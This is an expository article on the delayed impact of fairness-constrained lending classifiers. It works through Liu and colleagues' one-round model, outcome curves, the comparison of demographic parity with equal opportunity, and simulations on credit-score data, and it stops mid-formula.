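# Delayed impact of classifiers on groups: long-term improvement, stagnation and decline as fairness criteria

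## What does it mean for a classifier to improve or harm a group over time?

The delayed impact of a classifier is the change its decisions cause in a group's later condition. A classifier is a rule that uses what an institution knows about a person to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or admit a student. Computers now learn many such rules from past records. A borrower who repays a loan becomes a better credit risk and one who defaults becomes a worse one, so a lender's decisions partly shape the prospects of the same population years later. Research on delayed impact examines whether a group ends up better or worse off as a result, particularly under the constraints that computer scientists have proposed to make classifiers fair.

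Lending is the usual example. Each applicant has a credit score that summarizes how likely they are to repay. The lender picks a threshold and lends to everyone above it. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and scores in group A are lower on average.

Suppose that people with high scores repay 90% of the time, people with medium scores 70% and people with low scores 50%. Suppose also that out of every 100 people in group A, 20 have high scores, 30 medium and 50 low, while in group B, 50 have high scores, 30 medium and 20 low.

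### Three rules for the same lender

A lender with no fairness constraint maximises profit by lending to everyone whose loan it expects to make money on. If only applicants with high scores qualify, it lends to 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Both groups face the same threshold, so the gap in lending rates comes entirely from their different score distributions.

Demographic parity requires the selection rate (the share of a group that the lender selects) to be equal across groups. The lender still tries to maximize profit, but it now has to lend to a larger share of group A, a smaller share of group B, or both.

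Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve the same percentage of each group's members who would repay. This percentage is the group's true positive rate. In group A, 64 of every 100 people would repay a loan (18 with high scores, 21 with middling scores and 25 with low ones). The high-scores-only lender approves 18 of those 64, or 28%. In group B it approves 45 of 76, or 59%.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can easily happen when it has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity always allows a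 perfect predictor, because such a predictor selects everyone in both groups who would repay.

Researchers call both criteria static because an auditor can check either one with a single snapshot of the population that shows who applied, who got a loan and who would have repaid. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan trace this to the mathematics of classification in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The theory represents a population as a probability distribution that stays fixed no matter what anyone does with a prediction. In their counterexample, a school predicts which students will drop out and then helps them, so fewer do.

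The snapshot also limits what a comparison of fairness rules can show. Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and demographic parity kept 69.8%. These figures measure what each rule cost the lender, but not what happened next to the borrowers who got loans only because of the rule.

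In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) observed that people justify fairness criteria intuitively, as protection for a disadvantaged group, often without a rigorous argument that the criteria protect it. They asked whether the criteria benefit the group, when the criteria do better than profit-seeking alone, and when profit-seeking already works in the borrower's favour. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note that researchers still commonly weigh performance against fairness on a historical, static dataset.

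### The one-round model

To answer the question, Liu and colleagues built a model of a single round of lending. It has five ingredients. Two of them describe the group and the policy:

- p_j(x) is the share of group j that has score x. In the example, p_A(high) is 0.2.
- s_j(x) is the probability that the policy selects a person from group j with score x. Under a threshold it is 1 above the line and 0 below, with a lottery allowed exactly at the line.

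The third is the repayment probability ρ(x), the chance that a selected person with score x repays. The last two say what a loan is worth, first to the lender and then to the borrower, and both are weighted averages over the two ways a loan can end:

u(x) = ρ(x) · u₊ + (1 − ρ(x)) · u₋

Δ(x) = ρ(x) · c₊ + (1 − ρ(x)) · c₋

Here u₊ is the lender's profit on a repaid loan, and u₋ is its loss on a default, written as a negative number. c₊ is the number of points a borrower's score gains after repayment, and c₋, also negative, is the change after a default. So u(x) is the lender's expected profit from a loan to a borrower with score x, and Δ(x) is the borrower's expected score change.

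Each formula has a break-even point. The lender expects to make money when ρ(x) exceeds −u₋ / (u₊ − u₋), and the borrower's score should rise when ρ(x) exceeds −c₋ / (c₊ − c₋). In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, and the borrower's score rises 75 points for repayment and falls 150 for default. The lender then breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, and the borrower at 67%.

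Between those two figures lie people whom a loan would probably help and whom a profit-seeking lender turns away. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call them investment candidates, and sort all applicants by the signs of u and Δ:

| | Score expected to rise or hold (Δ ≥ 0) | Score expected to fall (Δ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender expects to profit or break even (u ≥ 0)** | profitable and improving | extractive candidates |
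| **Lender expects a loss (u < 0)** | investment candidates | unprofitable and degrading |

Extractive candidates are the people a lender can profit from while their scores go down. Liu and colleagues assume that there are none, meaning that Δ(x) is positive wherever u(x) is positive. They reason that a bank risks more than the borrower, because it loses the whole amount lent if the borrower defaults and earns only interest if the borrower repays. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary bank loan but would be a poor one for a lender that gets most of its money back after a default, say by seizing a car.

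The effect on the whole group follows in two steps. A person in group j with score x gets a loan with probability s_j(x) and can then expect a change of Δ(x); without the loan the model has the score stay put. The expected change for that person is therefore s_j(x)Δ(x). Weighting by the number of people at each score and adding up gives the mean score change:

Δμ_j = Σ p_j(x) s_j(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x

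If the group's average score was μ_j before the round, it is expected to be μ_j + Δμ_j afterwards. The group undergoes long-term improvement if Δμ_j is positive, stagnation if it is zero and decline if it is negative. Liu and colleagues remark that many of their results still hold if Δμ_j measures a change in some other kind of well-being, so the score need not be a credit score.

With the simulation's values, a loan to someone in group A raises their score by an average of 52.5 points if it is high and 7.5 points if it is middling, and lowers it by an average of 37.5 points if it is low. The table shows the results for group A as the lender also lends to people with lower scores. Profit is per 100 members of the group, in units of the profit on one repaid loan.

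| Who gets a loan in group A | Selection rate | Lender's profit | Mean score change Δμ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only (the profit-maximising rule) | 20% | 10 | +10.5 |
| High and middling scores | 50% | −5 | +12.75 |
| The same, plus half of the low scores | 75% | −42.5 | +3.4 |
| The same, plus 68% of the low scores | 84% | −56 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | −80 | −6 |

As lending increases, the average first rises and then falls. Liu and colleagues draw this pattern as an "outcome curve" and use it to compare the fairness rules. Stagnation means that the average stays the same, which can happen even when individual scores change. In the fourth row, where the selection rate is 84%, 56 people have gained 75 points each and 28 have lost 150 each, so the gains and losses cancel. Lending to nobody would also produce stagnation. Whether the average is the right measure, given how much it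 can hide, is disputed.

### Harm compared with what?

"The fairness rule harmed the group" can mean two different things, and discussions of the 2018 result often run them together.

Harm can mean that a group's average score fell below its own average before the round. Liu and colleagues call this active harm, and it is the same as decline (Δμ_j < 0).

Harm can also be relative, meaning that the group did worse than it would have done under the profit-maximising rule, which the lender would follow if unconstrained. The third row of the table shows that relative harm can occur without active harm. Lending to 75% of group A raises its average score by 3.4 points, but the profit-maximising rule would have raised it by 10.5. A regulator who imposed the higher lending rate could truthfully report that scores went up, even though the group gained about seven points less than it would have without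 the regulation.

Relative improvement is the opposite of relative harm. In the second row, lending to half the group beats the profit-maximising rule by 2.25 points, but it turns the lender's profit on group A into a small loss.

Assuming there are no extractive candidates, any policy that causes active harm also causes relative harm. The profit-maximising rule then selects only people whose scores are expected to rise or stay the same, so it cannot lower the group's average, and any policy that does lower it does worse than that rule. Without that assumption, a policy can cause active harm without relative harm. If a default costs the lender only 0.8 times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 44%, lends to everyone in group A and lowers the group's average score by 6 points. A constraint that limited the fall to 3 points would cause both active harm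 and relative improvement. Anyone who wants to require that a classifier "do no harm" therefore first has to choose what to compare it with, and where lending is predatory, matching the profit-maximising rule is a very weak requirement.

### What the model leaves out

"Long-term" in the 2018 paper means one round, in which the lender decides, borrowers repay or default, and scores change. Liu and colleagues justify stopping there because the designer of a system usually knows when someone will next evaluate and perhaps rebuild it, and because over longer periods the state of the economy may outweigh the effect of selection. They add that nothing in the formal model prevents anyone from running it repeatedly. Later authors sometimes overlook the one-round limit. Jabbari and Wang, for example, credit the paper with showing what happens when a lender enforces static criteria repeatedly, which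 is a separate question with its own literature. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), more accurately classifies the model under "one-step feedback". Another survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), treats it as one case of a wider problem, in which using a predictive model changes the population it makes predictions about.

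The model also assumes that two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to, so ρ(x) has no subscript for the group. Hardt and colleagues call this property matching frequencies. It can fail if, for instance, a scoring company systematically underrates one group, because members of that group then repay more often than other people with the same scores. Liu and colleagues let ρ differ between groups to fit the records when they used real credit data.

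How strong this assumption is depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues sketch two uses of their model beyond credit. In advertising, x is a person's interest in a product, and someone who sees an unwanted advertisement may lose interest. An agency that targets only the most interested people can leave behind a group whose interest starts out lower. As an example, they cite 1980s home computer advertisements, which were aimed at men and arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing. In college admissions, x is a student's preparedness, and success might mean graduating. They doubt that any single number captures enough about a student and suggest using several measures instead.

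The basic model's most consequential simplification is that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. This is roughly right for credit. Liu and colleagues concede that a denied application can lower a score slightly, but much less than a default does. The model still reflects the effect of wrongful refusals on groups. If the lender turns away creditworthy people more often in group A than in group B, B's average score rises faster and the gap between the groups widens.

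Elsewhere a refusal can do real damage, and the 2018 paper gives a variant for such cases. Write Δ₀(x) for the expected score change of a person whom the institution refuses. Each person now contributes Δ(x) if selected and Δ₀(x) if not:

Δμ_j = Σ p_j(x) [ s_j(x) Δ(x) + (1 − s_j(x)) Δ₀(x) ]

Rearranging separates the part that depends on the policy from the part that does not:

Δμ_j = Σ p_j(x) s_j(x) [ Δ(x) − Δ₀(x) ] + Σ p_j(x) Δ₀(x)

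The first sum has the same form as before, except that the benefit of selection is measured relative to refusal. The second is the fixed amount the group would gain or lose if the institution selected no one. Valdrighi and colleagues use a simple version in which every refusal changes the score by the same amount, r. For lending, they set r to zero. For medicine, they suggest a negative r, because an untreated illness advances, and no penalty for failure, because a treatment that does not work leaves the patient no worse.

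When r is negative, "worse than before" and "worse than if the institution had selected no one" are different tests, though they are the same in the basic model. If each refusal lowers a person's score by 5 points, a policy that selects nobody lowers the average by 5, and a hospital with too few beds could show a decline in every group however well it chose its patients. Relative harm does not have this problem, because the fixed amount appears under both policies and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

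## When do equal selection rates or equal true positive rates lower a group's average score?

A fairness rule lowers a group's average score when it leads the lender to approve so many weak applicants that the group's borrowers lose more points by defaulting than they gain by repaying. Whether this happens depends on how scores are spread in both groups, what a default costs the lender, and how large each group is. Liu and colleagues worked out the conditions for the one-round model. An example with five score levels can illustrate most of them.

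| Score level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment probability ρ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share of group A | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of group B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Lender's expected profit u | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Expected score change Δ | −82.5 | −37.5 | +7.5 | +30 | +52.5 |

Group A makes up 16% of applicants and group B 84%. As before, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 150, so the borrower breaks even at a repayment chance of 67%. The lender now earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it breaks even at 75%. Applicants at level 3 have a repayment chance between these two figures, so they are investment candidates.

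The three rules then produce these results, with profit counted per 100 applicants:

| Rule | A selected | B selected | Δμ_A | Δμ_B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising rule | 20% | 80% | +8.25 | +35.25 | 31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −5.25 | +35.25 | 24.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 42% | 50% | +8.95 | +26.25 | 25.5 |

Compared with profit maximisation, demographic parity quadruples lending to group A and turns the group's gain of 8.25 points into a loss of 5.25. Equal opportunity roughly doubles lending to A and slightly increases the group's gain. It also cuts lending to B from 80% to 50%, which reduces that group's gain by 9 points. The gap between the groups therefore narrows under equal opportunity mostly because B gains less.

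### Why the lender uses a threshold

Suppose the lender approves someone from group A at level 2 and refuses someone from the same group at level 4. Swapping them keeps the number of loans the same but raises the lender's expected profit by 1.2 and the group's expected total score by 67.5 points. Any policy that sometimes passes over a higher score for a lower one in the same group allows a swap like this. Once the lender has made every such swap, it has a threshold policy.

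Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if u(x) and Δ(x) both increase with the score, then for any policy there is a threshold policy with the same selection rate that is at least as good for both the lender and the group. Swapping applicants within a group doesn't change its selection rate, so it preserves demographic parity. A lender under demographic parity therefore uses thresholds, as an unconstrained lender does.

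Equal opportunity needs a slightly different argument, because a swap has to preserve the number of approved people who would repay. One applicant at level 4 counts for 0.8 of a repayer and one at level 2 for 0.5, so it takes 1.6 applicants at level 2 to replace one at level 4. What matters to the lender is then its profit per expected repayer, u(x)/ρ(x), and the proof requires this ratio to increase with the score. In the lending model it always does, since

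u(x)/ρ(x) = u₊ + u₋ · (1 − ρ(x)) / ρ(x)

and u₋ is negative. On the five levels the ratio runs −6, −2, −0.29, +0.25, +0.67.

The thresholds can differ between groups. In the example, under demographic parity the lender approves people down to level 2 in group A but only down to level 4 in group B. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) also describes the most accurate classifier under either fairness rule as a separate threshold for each group. Jabbari and Wang prove that thresholds remain optimal when the rule instead limits the gap between the two groups' average scores after the round. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gives practical reasons for studying thresholds, namely that they are intuitive, already widespread and need little computation.

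### The outcome curve

When the lender uses a threshold, the selection rate alone determines who in a group gets a loan and therefore how much the group's mean score changes. The outcome curve plots this change against the selection rate.

The marginal applicant in group j is the next person the lender would approve after approving a share β of the group, and x_j(β) is that person's score. The slope of the outcome curve at β is Δ(x_j(β)), the person's expected score change. For example, at a selection rate of 30% in group A, the marginal applicant is at level 3 and has an expected gain of 7.5 points, so lending to another 1% of the group adds 1% of 7.5 points, or 0.075, to the group's average score.

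As the lender extends loans to people with lower scores, Δ falls, and so does the slope of the curve. The curve is therefore concave, which means that once it starts to fall, it cannot rise again. Group A's curve has five straight pieces, one for each score level. It rises steeply through levels 5 and 4 and gently through level 3, then falls through levels 2 and 1, reaching −21.75 points if everyone gets a loan.

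Liu and colleagues mark four selection rates on the curve:

| Selection rate in group A | What happens there | Δμ_A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | the profit-maximising rule stops | +8.25 |
| 40% | the curve peaks | +9.75 |
| 44% | the gain is back to what profit maximisation would give | +8.25 |
| 66% | the gain is back to zero | 0 |

Any selection rate between 20% and 44% raises group A's average score more than profit maximisation does. From 44% to 66% the average still rises, but by less than under profit maximisation, so the group suffers relative harm. Above 66%, which Liu and colleagues call the harm threshold, the average declines. Rates below 20% also cause relative harm, because the lender turns away people whom a loan would help.

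The curve starts at zero because a refusal has no effect in the basic model. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that this may be inaccurate, since a refusal can cause money troubles. If each refusal lowered the applicant's score by 5 points, group A's curve would start at −5, cross zero at a selection rate of about 9%, peak at 40% as before and return to zero at about 61%. Lending to too few people would then also lower the group's average. Liu and colleagues state that their results still hold in such cases if the benefit of selection over refusal increases with the score and the profit-maximising rule does not lower the group's average.

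### Why profit maximisation does not cause decline

The assumption that there are no extractive candidates means the lender is stricter than the borrower's own interest requires. In the linear model, a default costs the lender 3 times what a repaid loan earns and lowers the borrower's score by 2 times the points that repayment adds. The assumption holds because the lender's ratio is larger.

The profit-maximising selection rate is therefore at or below the rate where the outcome curve peaks, so the group's mean score change lies between zero and the curve's maximum.

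When the two ratios are reversed, profit maximisation can cause decline, but does not always. If a default cost the lender 1.5 instead of 3, the lender would break even at 60% and the borrower at 67%. No score level in the example falls between the two, so no loan would be profitable for the lender but harmful on average to the borrower. The lender would approve 40% of A, which is the peak.

Under the assumption, a fairness rule can raise a group's average score more than profit maximisation does only by selecting investment candidates. In group A, these are the 20% at level 3. If a group had none, profit maximisation would already give it the highest average that any selection rate could.

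### How each rule fixes the selection rate

Like the outcome curve, the lender's profit is concave in the selection rate, because each further applicant is worth less to the lender than the one before. The lender therefore keeps lending until the next step would lose money, and the rule it follows determines what counts as a step.

Write n_A and n_B for the two groups' shares of all applicants, and ρ̄_j for the share of group j that would repay if everyone in it got a loan. In the example ρ̄_A is 57% and ρ̄_B is 80%. The lender stops where the following quantities reach zero:

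- Profit maximisation: u(x_j(β_j)), separately for each group.
- Demographic parity: n_A · u(x_A(β)) + n_B · u(x_B(β)), where β is the common selection rate.
- Equal opportunity: n_A · ρ̄_A · u(x_A(β_A)) / ρ(x_A(β_A)) + n_B · ρ̄_B · u(x_B(β_B)) / ρ(x_B(β_B)), where β_A and β_B are selection rates that give both groups the same true positive rate.

With only a few score levels these quantities jump past zero instead of landing on it, and the lender stops at the jump.

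Under demographic parity, the lender accepts losses in one group as long as profits in the other exceed them. Take 100 applicants, 16 from A and 84 from B, and suppose the common selection rate is 50%. The lender then refuses about 25 people from B at level 4, who together would bring in a profit of 5.04. To approve them, it must also raise A's rate to 80%, making 4.8 more loans at level 2, each with an expected loss of 1. The lender gains 0.24 overall, so it makes those loans, and group A's average score falls below its starting value.

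Under equal opportunity, the lender considers the same 25 people from B. Lending to them would raise B's true positive rate by 30 percentage points, so A's would have to rise by as much. Applicants at level 2 repay less often than group A as a whole (50% against 57%), so the lender would need to lend to 34% of group A, rather than 30%, to achieve that rise. The expected loss on those loans, about 5.5 of them, exceeds the 5.04 the lender would earn from B, so it refuses the 25 people from B. Equal opportunity would require less than one more loan to A per 100 applicants than equal selection rates, but that difference determines whether the rule helps or harms group A.

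Liu and colleagues note that the same method works for any constraint that equalises a weighted selection rate across the groups, provided that the weights are positive and that profit divided by the weight increases with the score.

### How group size changes the result

Each rule can help group A and each can harm it, even when neither group's scores change. In the example, varying only group A's share of applicants gives the following selection rates and mean score changes for A:

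| Group A's share of applicants | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14.9% | 80% selected, −5.25 | 76% selected, −3.87 |
| 14.9% to 16.7% | 80% selected, −5.25 | 42% selected, +8.95 |
| 16.7% to 31.9% | 50% selected, +6.00 | 42% selected, +8.95 |
| 31.9% to 37.5% | 50% selected, +6.00 | 40% selected, +9.75 |
| 37.5% to 75% | 40% selected, +9.75 | 40% selected, +9.75 |

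A small group fares worst because the lender's losses on it barely affect total profit. When nearly all applicants belong to B, the lender can satisfy either rule most cheaply by keeping its profitable loans to B and lending to as many people in A as the rule requires. When A is larger, this costs more, so the lender reduces its lending to B instead. If A made up more than 77% of applicants, the lender would satisfy either rule by keeping A's selection rate at the profit-maximising 20% and reducing only its lending to B.

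The bottom row illustrates Corollary 3.2 of Liu and colleagues, which says that each rule can beat profit maximisation. For demographic parity the corollary needs two conditions: the profit-maximising lender selects a larger share of B than of A, and A has room to gain from extra lending. There is then a range of group sizes for which demographic parity moves A into the zone of relative improvement. The corollary gives a similar condition for equal opportunity. (One inequality in the printed proof of that second part points the wrong way. Equal opportunity selects more than a given rate when group A is smaller than the cutoff, not larger.)

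Corollaries 3.3 and 3.4 cover the opposite case, in which a rule selects too many people. Choose any selection rate β between the two groups' profit-maximising rates. Demographic parity pushes group A beyond β whenever A's share of applicants is below

n₀ = 1 / (1 − u(x_A(β)) / u(x_B(β)))

We can find when the rule causes decline by setting β to the harm threshold of 66%. The marginal applicant in A is then at level 2, where u is −1, and the marginal applicant in B is at level 4, where u is 0.2. The formula gives 1/(1 + 5), or 16.7%, the cutoff in the table. The corresponding formula for equal opportunity gives 14.9%.

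Demographic parity can lower A's average score only if the lender's unconstrained selection rate for B is above the harm threshold for A, however small A is. The common selection rate always lies between the two groups' profit-maximising rates, because below both every further loan is profitable and above both every further loan loses money. If a default cost the lender 5 instead of 3, the lender would lend to only 50% of B when unconstrained, so demographic parity could not lower A's average. With A at 16% of applicants, demographic parity would select 50% of both groups and raise A's average by 6 points, compared with 5.25 under profit maximisation.

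For equal opportunity, the test is whether the unconstrained lender's true positive rate in B exceeds the rate A would have at its harm threshold. In the main example it does, since the rate is 86% in B and would be 77% in A.

The sharp contrast between the two rules in the main example thus depends on A's share of applicants falling within a range less than two percentage points wide. If A made up 17% of applicants, demographic parity would raise its average by 6 points, and if A made up 14%, both rules would lower it. The change is abrupt because the example has only five score levels. With many levels, the selection rate would change more gradually as the group grew, but in the same direction.

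### Which of the two fairness rules is safer?

Corollary 3.5 describes cases in which equal opportunity is the safer rule. The two groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards, and the repayment probability must rise linearly with the score. Lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average must also raise that average, which seems a modest requirement. For a range of group sizes, demographic parity then lowers A's average score while equal opportunity raises it. Whenever demographic parity raises A's average in these cases, equal opportunity does too. This is because B, with its higher scores, has a larger share of people who would repay, so equal true positive rates correspond to a lower selection rate in A than in B.

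Real groups seldom have distributions of exactly the same shape, and other shapes can reverse the ranking. Liu and colleagues report cases in which equal opportunity causes harm and demographic parity causes improvement. The same five levels and the same lender can produce such a case, with group A still making up 16% of applicants. In this example, half of group B is at level 5 and half is at level 1. In group A, 10% are at level 4, 35% at level 3, 45% at level 2 and 10% at level 1.

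| Rule | A selected | B selected | Δμ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising rule | 10% | 50% | +3.00 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | +3.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 67% | 50% | −2.63 |

Here the people in B who would repay are easy to identify, and lending to the top half of the group reaches 75% of them. In A they are spread across the middle levels, mixed with many who would not repay, so the lender has to approve two-thirds of the group to reach 75% of them. Equal opportunity requires these two percentages to match but doesn't directly limit how many bad loans the lender makes.

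Equal opportunity can also fail by selecting too few people. Corollary 3.6 covers the case where profit maximisation gives group A a lower selection rate than group B but a higher true positive rate. Liu and colleagues call the result surprising and attribute it to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 60% of group A is at level 5 and 40% at level 1, while 70% of group B is at level 5 and 30% at level 3. Group A is worse off by any reasonable standard, because a smaller share of A than of B reaches each level above 1.

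A profit-maximising lender approves everyone at level 5. That includes 82% of the people in A who would repay, because hardly anyone at level 1 would, but only 75% of those in B, where many people at level 3 would also repay. To equalise these true positive rates, the lender has to lower A's or raise B's. Turning away good borrowers in A is cheaper because A makes up only 16% of applicants. A's selection rate then falls from 60% to 55%, and its average score gain falls from 31.5 points to 28.9.

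Demographic parity never selects a smaller share of A than profit maximisation does, as long as the unconstrained lender favours B. But in this example it selects 70% of A, including a quarter of the people at level 1, and A's gain falls further, to 23.3 points. Both rules therefore cause relative harm, equal opportunity by lending too little to A and demographic parity by lending too much.

The corollary states that equal opportunity selects strictly fewer people from A in these circumstances. This holds when scores are fine-grained enough for the marginal borrower to be exactly at the lender's break-even point. With only a few score levels, the lender may prefer to change its approvals in B instead. If A made up more than 35% of applicants in this last example, the lender would keep lending to 60% of A and would approve some people from B at level 3.

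### Soft constraints

An institution may be unable to meet a fairness rule exactly, or unwilling to. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a lender that maximises its profit minus a penalty for the gap between the groups. For demographic parity with the simplest penalty, it maximises

profit − λ · |β_A − β_B|

where λ sets how heavily the gap counts and profit is the average per applicant. They prove that the lender still uses thresholds and that the gap never widens as λ increases. At λ = 0 the lender follows the profit-maximising rule. With this penalty it reaches full demographic parity at some finite λ and stays there. If the penalty uses the gap in true positive rates instead, the endpoint is equal opportunity.

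They conclude that soft constraints lead to qualitatively the same findings as strict ones. That is fair as a statement about what can happen, but a partial penalty can do much better than either extreme. In the five-level example the lender's choices change at two values of λ:

| Penalty weight λ | A selected | B selected | Δμ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.032 | 20% | 80% | +8.25 |
| 0.032 to 0.16 | 40% | 80% | +9.75 |
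| Above 0.16 | 80% | 80% | −5.25 |

In the middle range, group A reaches the peak of its outcome curve and group B loses nothing. The lender loses about 2% of its profit, compared with 22% under full demographic parity. A soft version of equal opportunity produces the same policy when λ is between roughly 0.026 and 0.168, but a heavier penalty makes the lender cut B back to 50%.

This happens because the lender narrows the gap at the lowest cost, by lending to the applicants in A just below the lender's break-even point. If that point is higher than the borrower's, these loans tend to help the people who get them. Valdrighi and colleagues likewise observe that when a small increase in the weight on fairness leaves the new threshold between the two break-even points, the newly approved applicants do not lose points on average. The penalty does not take borrowers' later scores into account,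 so it is hard to know when to stop raising λ. In the example, a slight increase past 0.16 takes group A from its best outcome straight into decline.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the effect on each group's threshold depends on how unfairness is measured. If the penalty applies to the gap between groups, a heavier weight never raises the disadvantaged group's threshold and never lowers the advantaged group's, so the lender may close the gap partly by refusing more people in B. If the penalty applies to the burden on the worse-off group, a heavier weight never raises either group's threshold. This second version, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, would prevent the kind of cut that equal opportunity imposes on B in the main example, but it would not stop the lender from selecting too many people in A.

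### When the lender underestimates a group

The results so far assume that the lender knows everyone's true score. Fairness rules compare better with profit maximisation if the lender systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender selects fewer people from that group than it would with accurate scores, under both profit maximisation and demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the error also meets a condition on how it affects the estimated true positive rates. Because the unconstrained lender then rejects some people it should approve, a rule that pushes it to lend more can increase lending further before it harms the group.

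Suppose the lender in the main example underestimates every group A member's probability of repayment by ten percentage points. It believes, for example, that people at level 5 repay 80% of the time, when they actually repay 90% of the time.

| Rule | A selected, true scores known | Δμ_A | A selected, group A underrated | Δμ_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising rule | 20% | +8.25 | 10% | +5.25 |
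| Demographic parity | 80% | −5.25 | 50% | +6.00 |
| Equal opportunity | 42% | +8.95 | 40% | +9.75 |

Under profit maximisation, the error leaves group A's average score 3 points lower than it would otherwise be. Under demographic parity, it prevents a decline, because the lender thinks loans at level 2 are even worse than they are and stops lending sooner. With this error, both fairness rules leave the group better off than profit maximisation does. The opposite error would raise selection rates and could make over-lending worse.

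The example assumes that the lender still ranks the members of group A correctly among themselves. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* relies on a similar property. The bias it studies changes the estimated probabilities but preserves their order, so a threshold on the biased estimates is equivalent to some threshold on the true probabilities. If the error also changed the order, the lender would approve some of the wrong people at any selection rate, and no fairness rule that only adjusts the threshold could fix that.

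*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that leave out some members of the disadvantaged group and mislabel others. If the bias is within certain limits, a learner that minimizes error on these data while satisfying equal opportunity finds the classifier that is best for the true population. Demographic parity cannot achieve this under the same kinds of bias, even when the true labels contain no noise.

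In that analysis, it helps if the disadvantaged group is small, because the large group then moves the small group's classifier towards the right answer. In the lending model, the same influence leads the lender to make too many loans to a small group. This influence corrects a mistake when the small group's low scores come from faulty records, but it causes defaults when the scores accurately reflect difficulty in repaying.

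## Do credit data bear the theory out?

American credit records provide two inputs to the one-round model, the distribution of scores in each group and the repayment rate at each score. Researchers who simulate lending with these records have had to assume the rest, although official statistics and lending experiments now give some idea of how borrowers fare.

In the simulations, demographic parity can cause decline with real score distributions and a plausible lender. The measurements support a heavy penalty for default, but the penalty varies with the borrower's score. A loan's effect also depends on facts about the borrower that the score leaves out.

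### Two lenders and the 2003 scores

Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores, which range from 300 to 850. Hardt and colleagues had used the same scores to calculate what each fairness rule costs a lender. Liu and colleagues compared Black borrowers with non-Hispanic white borrowers and took the groups' shares, 18% and 82%, from national demographic data. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months.

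These records don't show how a new loan changes a person's score, so Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment raises it by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. The borrower's expected score change is then zero when the chance of repayment is 2/3. If a default costs the lender k times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at k/(k + 1). Liu and colleagues tried k = 4, which gives 4/5, and k = 10, which gives 10/11. Both are above 2/3, so the theory predicts that profit maximisation will not cause decline. The effect of the fairness rules depends on the score distributions.

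| | Default costs 4 times the gain | Default costs 10 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's break-even repayment chance | 80% | 91% |
| Borrower's break-even repayment chance | 67% | 67% |
| Profit-maximising rule, Black group | no decline | no decline |
| Equal opportunity, Black group | no decline | no decline |
| Demographic parity, Black group | decline | no decline |

The stricter lender approves fewer white applicants, so the common selection rate under demographic parity stays below the Black group's harm threshold. The more lenient lender's common rate exceeds that threshold.

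With the more lenient lender, equal opportunity did no harm but little good, changing the Black group's average score by about as much as profit maximisation did. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness rules may help the minority group more when the lender is very strict, because the lender's interests then differ more from the borrowers'.

The simulation shows that decline under demographic parity is possible with real score distributions as well as invented ones. It doesn't show how common decline would be, because it covers only two values of k and one pair of group shares. In the records, Black people make up 12% of the two groups, rather than the 18% used in the simulation. A smaller share would, if anything, make over-lending under demographic parity worse. Lydia Liu's code repository *delayedimpact* contains the programs that produced the published figures, so anyone can try other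 values.

The records also conflict with the basic model's assumption of a single ρ(x) for both groups, so Liu and colleagues dropped it here. In Valdrighi and colleagues' analysis of the same data, a lender that needs an 83% chance of repayment sets its threshold at about 655 for Black applicants and about 600 for white applicants. At scores in this range, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score. This is the opposite of the case that favoured fairness rules, in which a lender underrates the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap could come from errors in the scores that differ by group, and that correcting the scores would allow a single ρ again.

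Another problem is that the model and the records define default differently. In the model, ρ(x) is the chance that a person repays the loan under consideration. The records show whether people fell behind on any account, whether or not they had just taken out a new loan. If a new loan makes existing debts harder to pay, the records overstate how well a person would do after approval.

### Can a fairer policy end up cheaper for the lender?

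On a fixed population, giving fairness more weight can never reduce the lender's loss. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether this trade-off still holds after the lender's decisions have changed the population. A policy that seemed a good compromise before the population changed might then be worse than a fairer one for both the lender and the applicants.

In their model the lender chooses thresholds that minimise

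(1 − λ) · (lender's loss) + λ · (unfairness)

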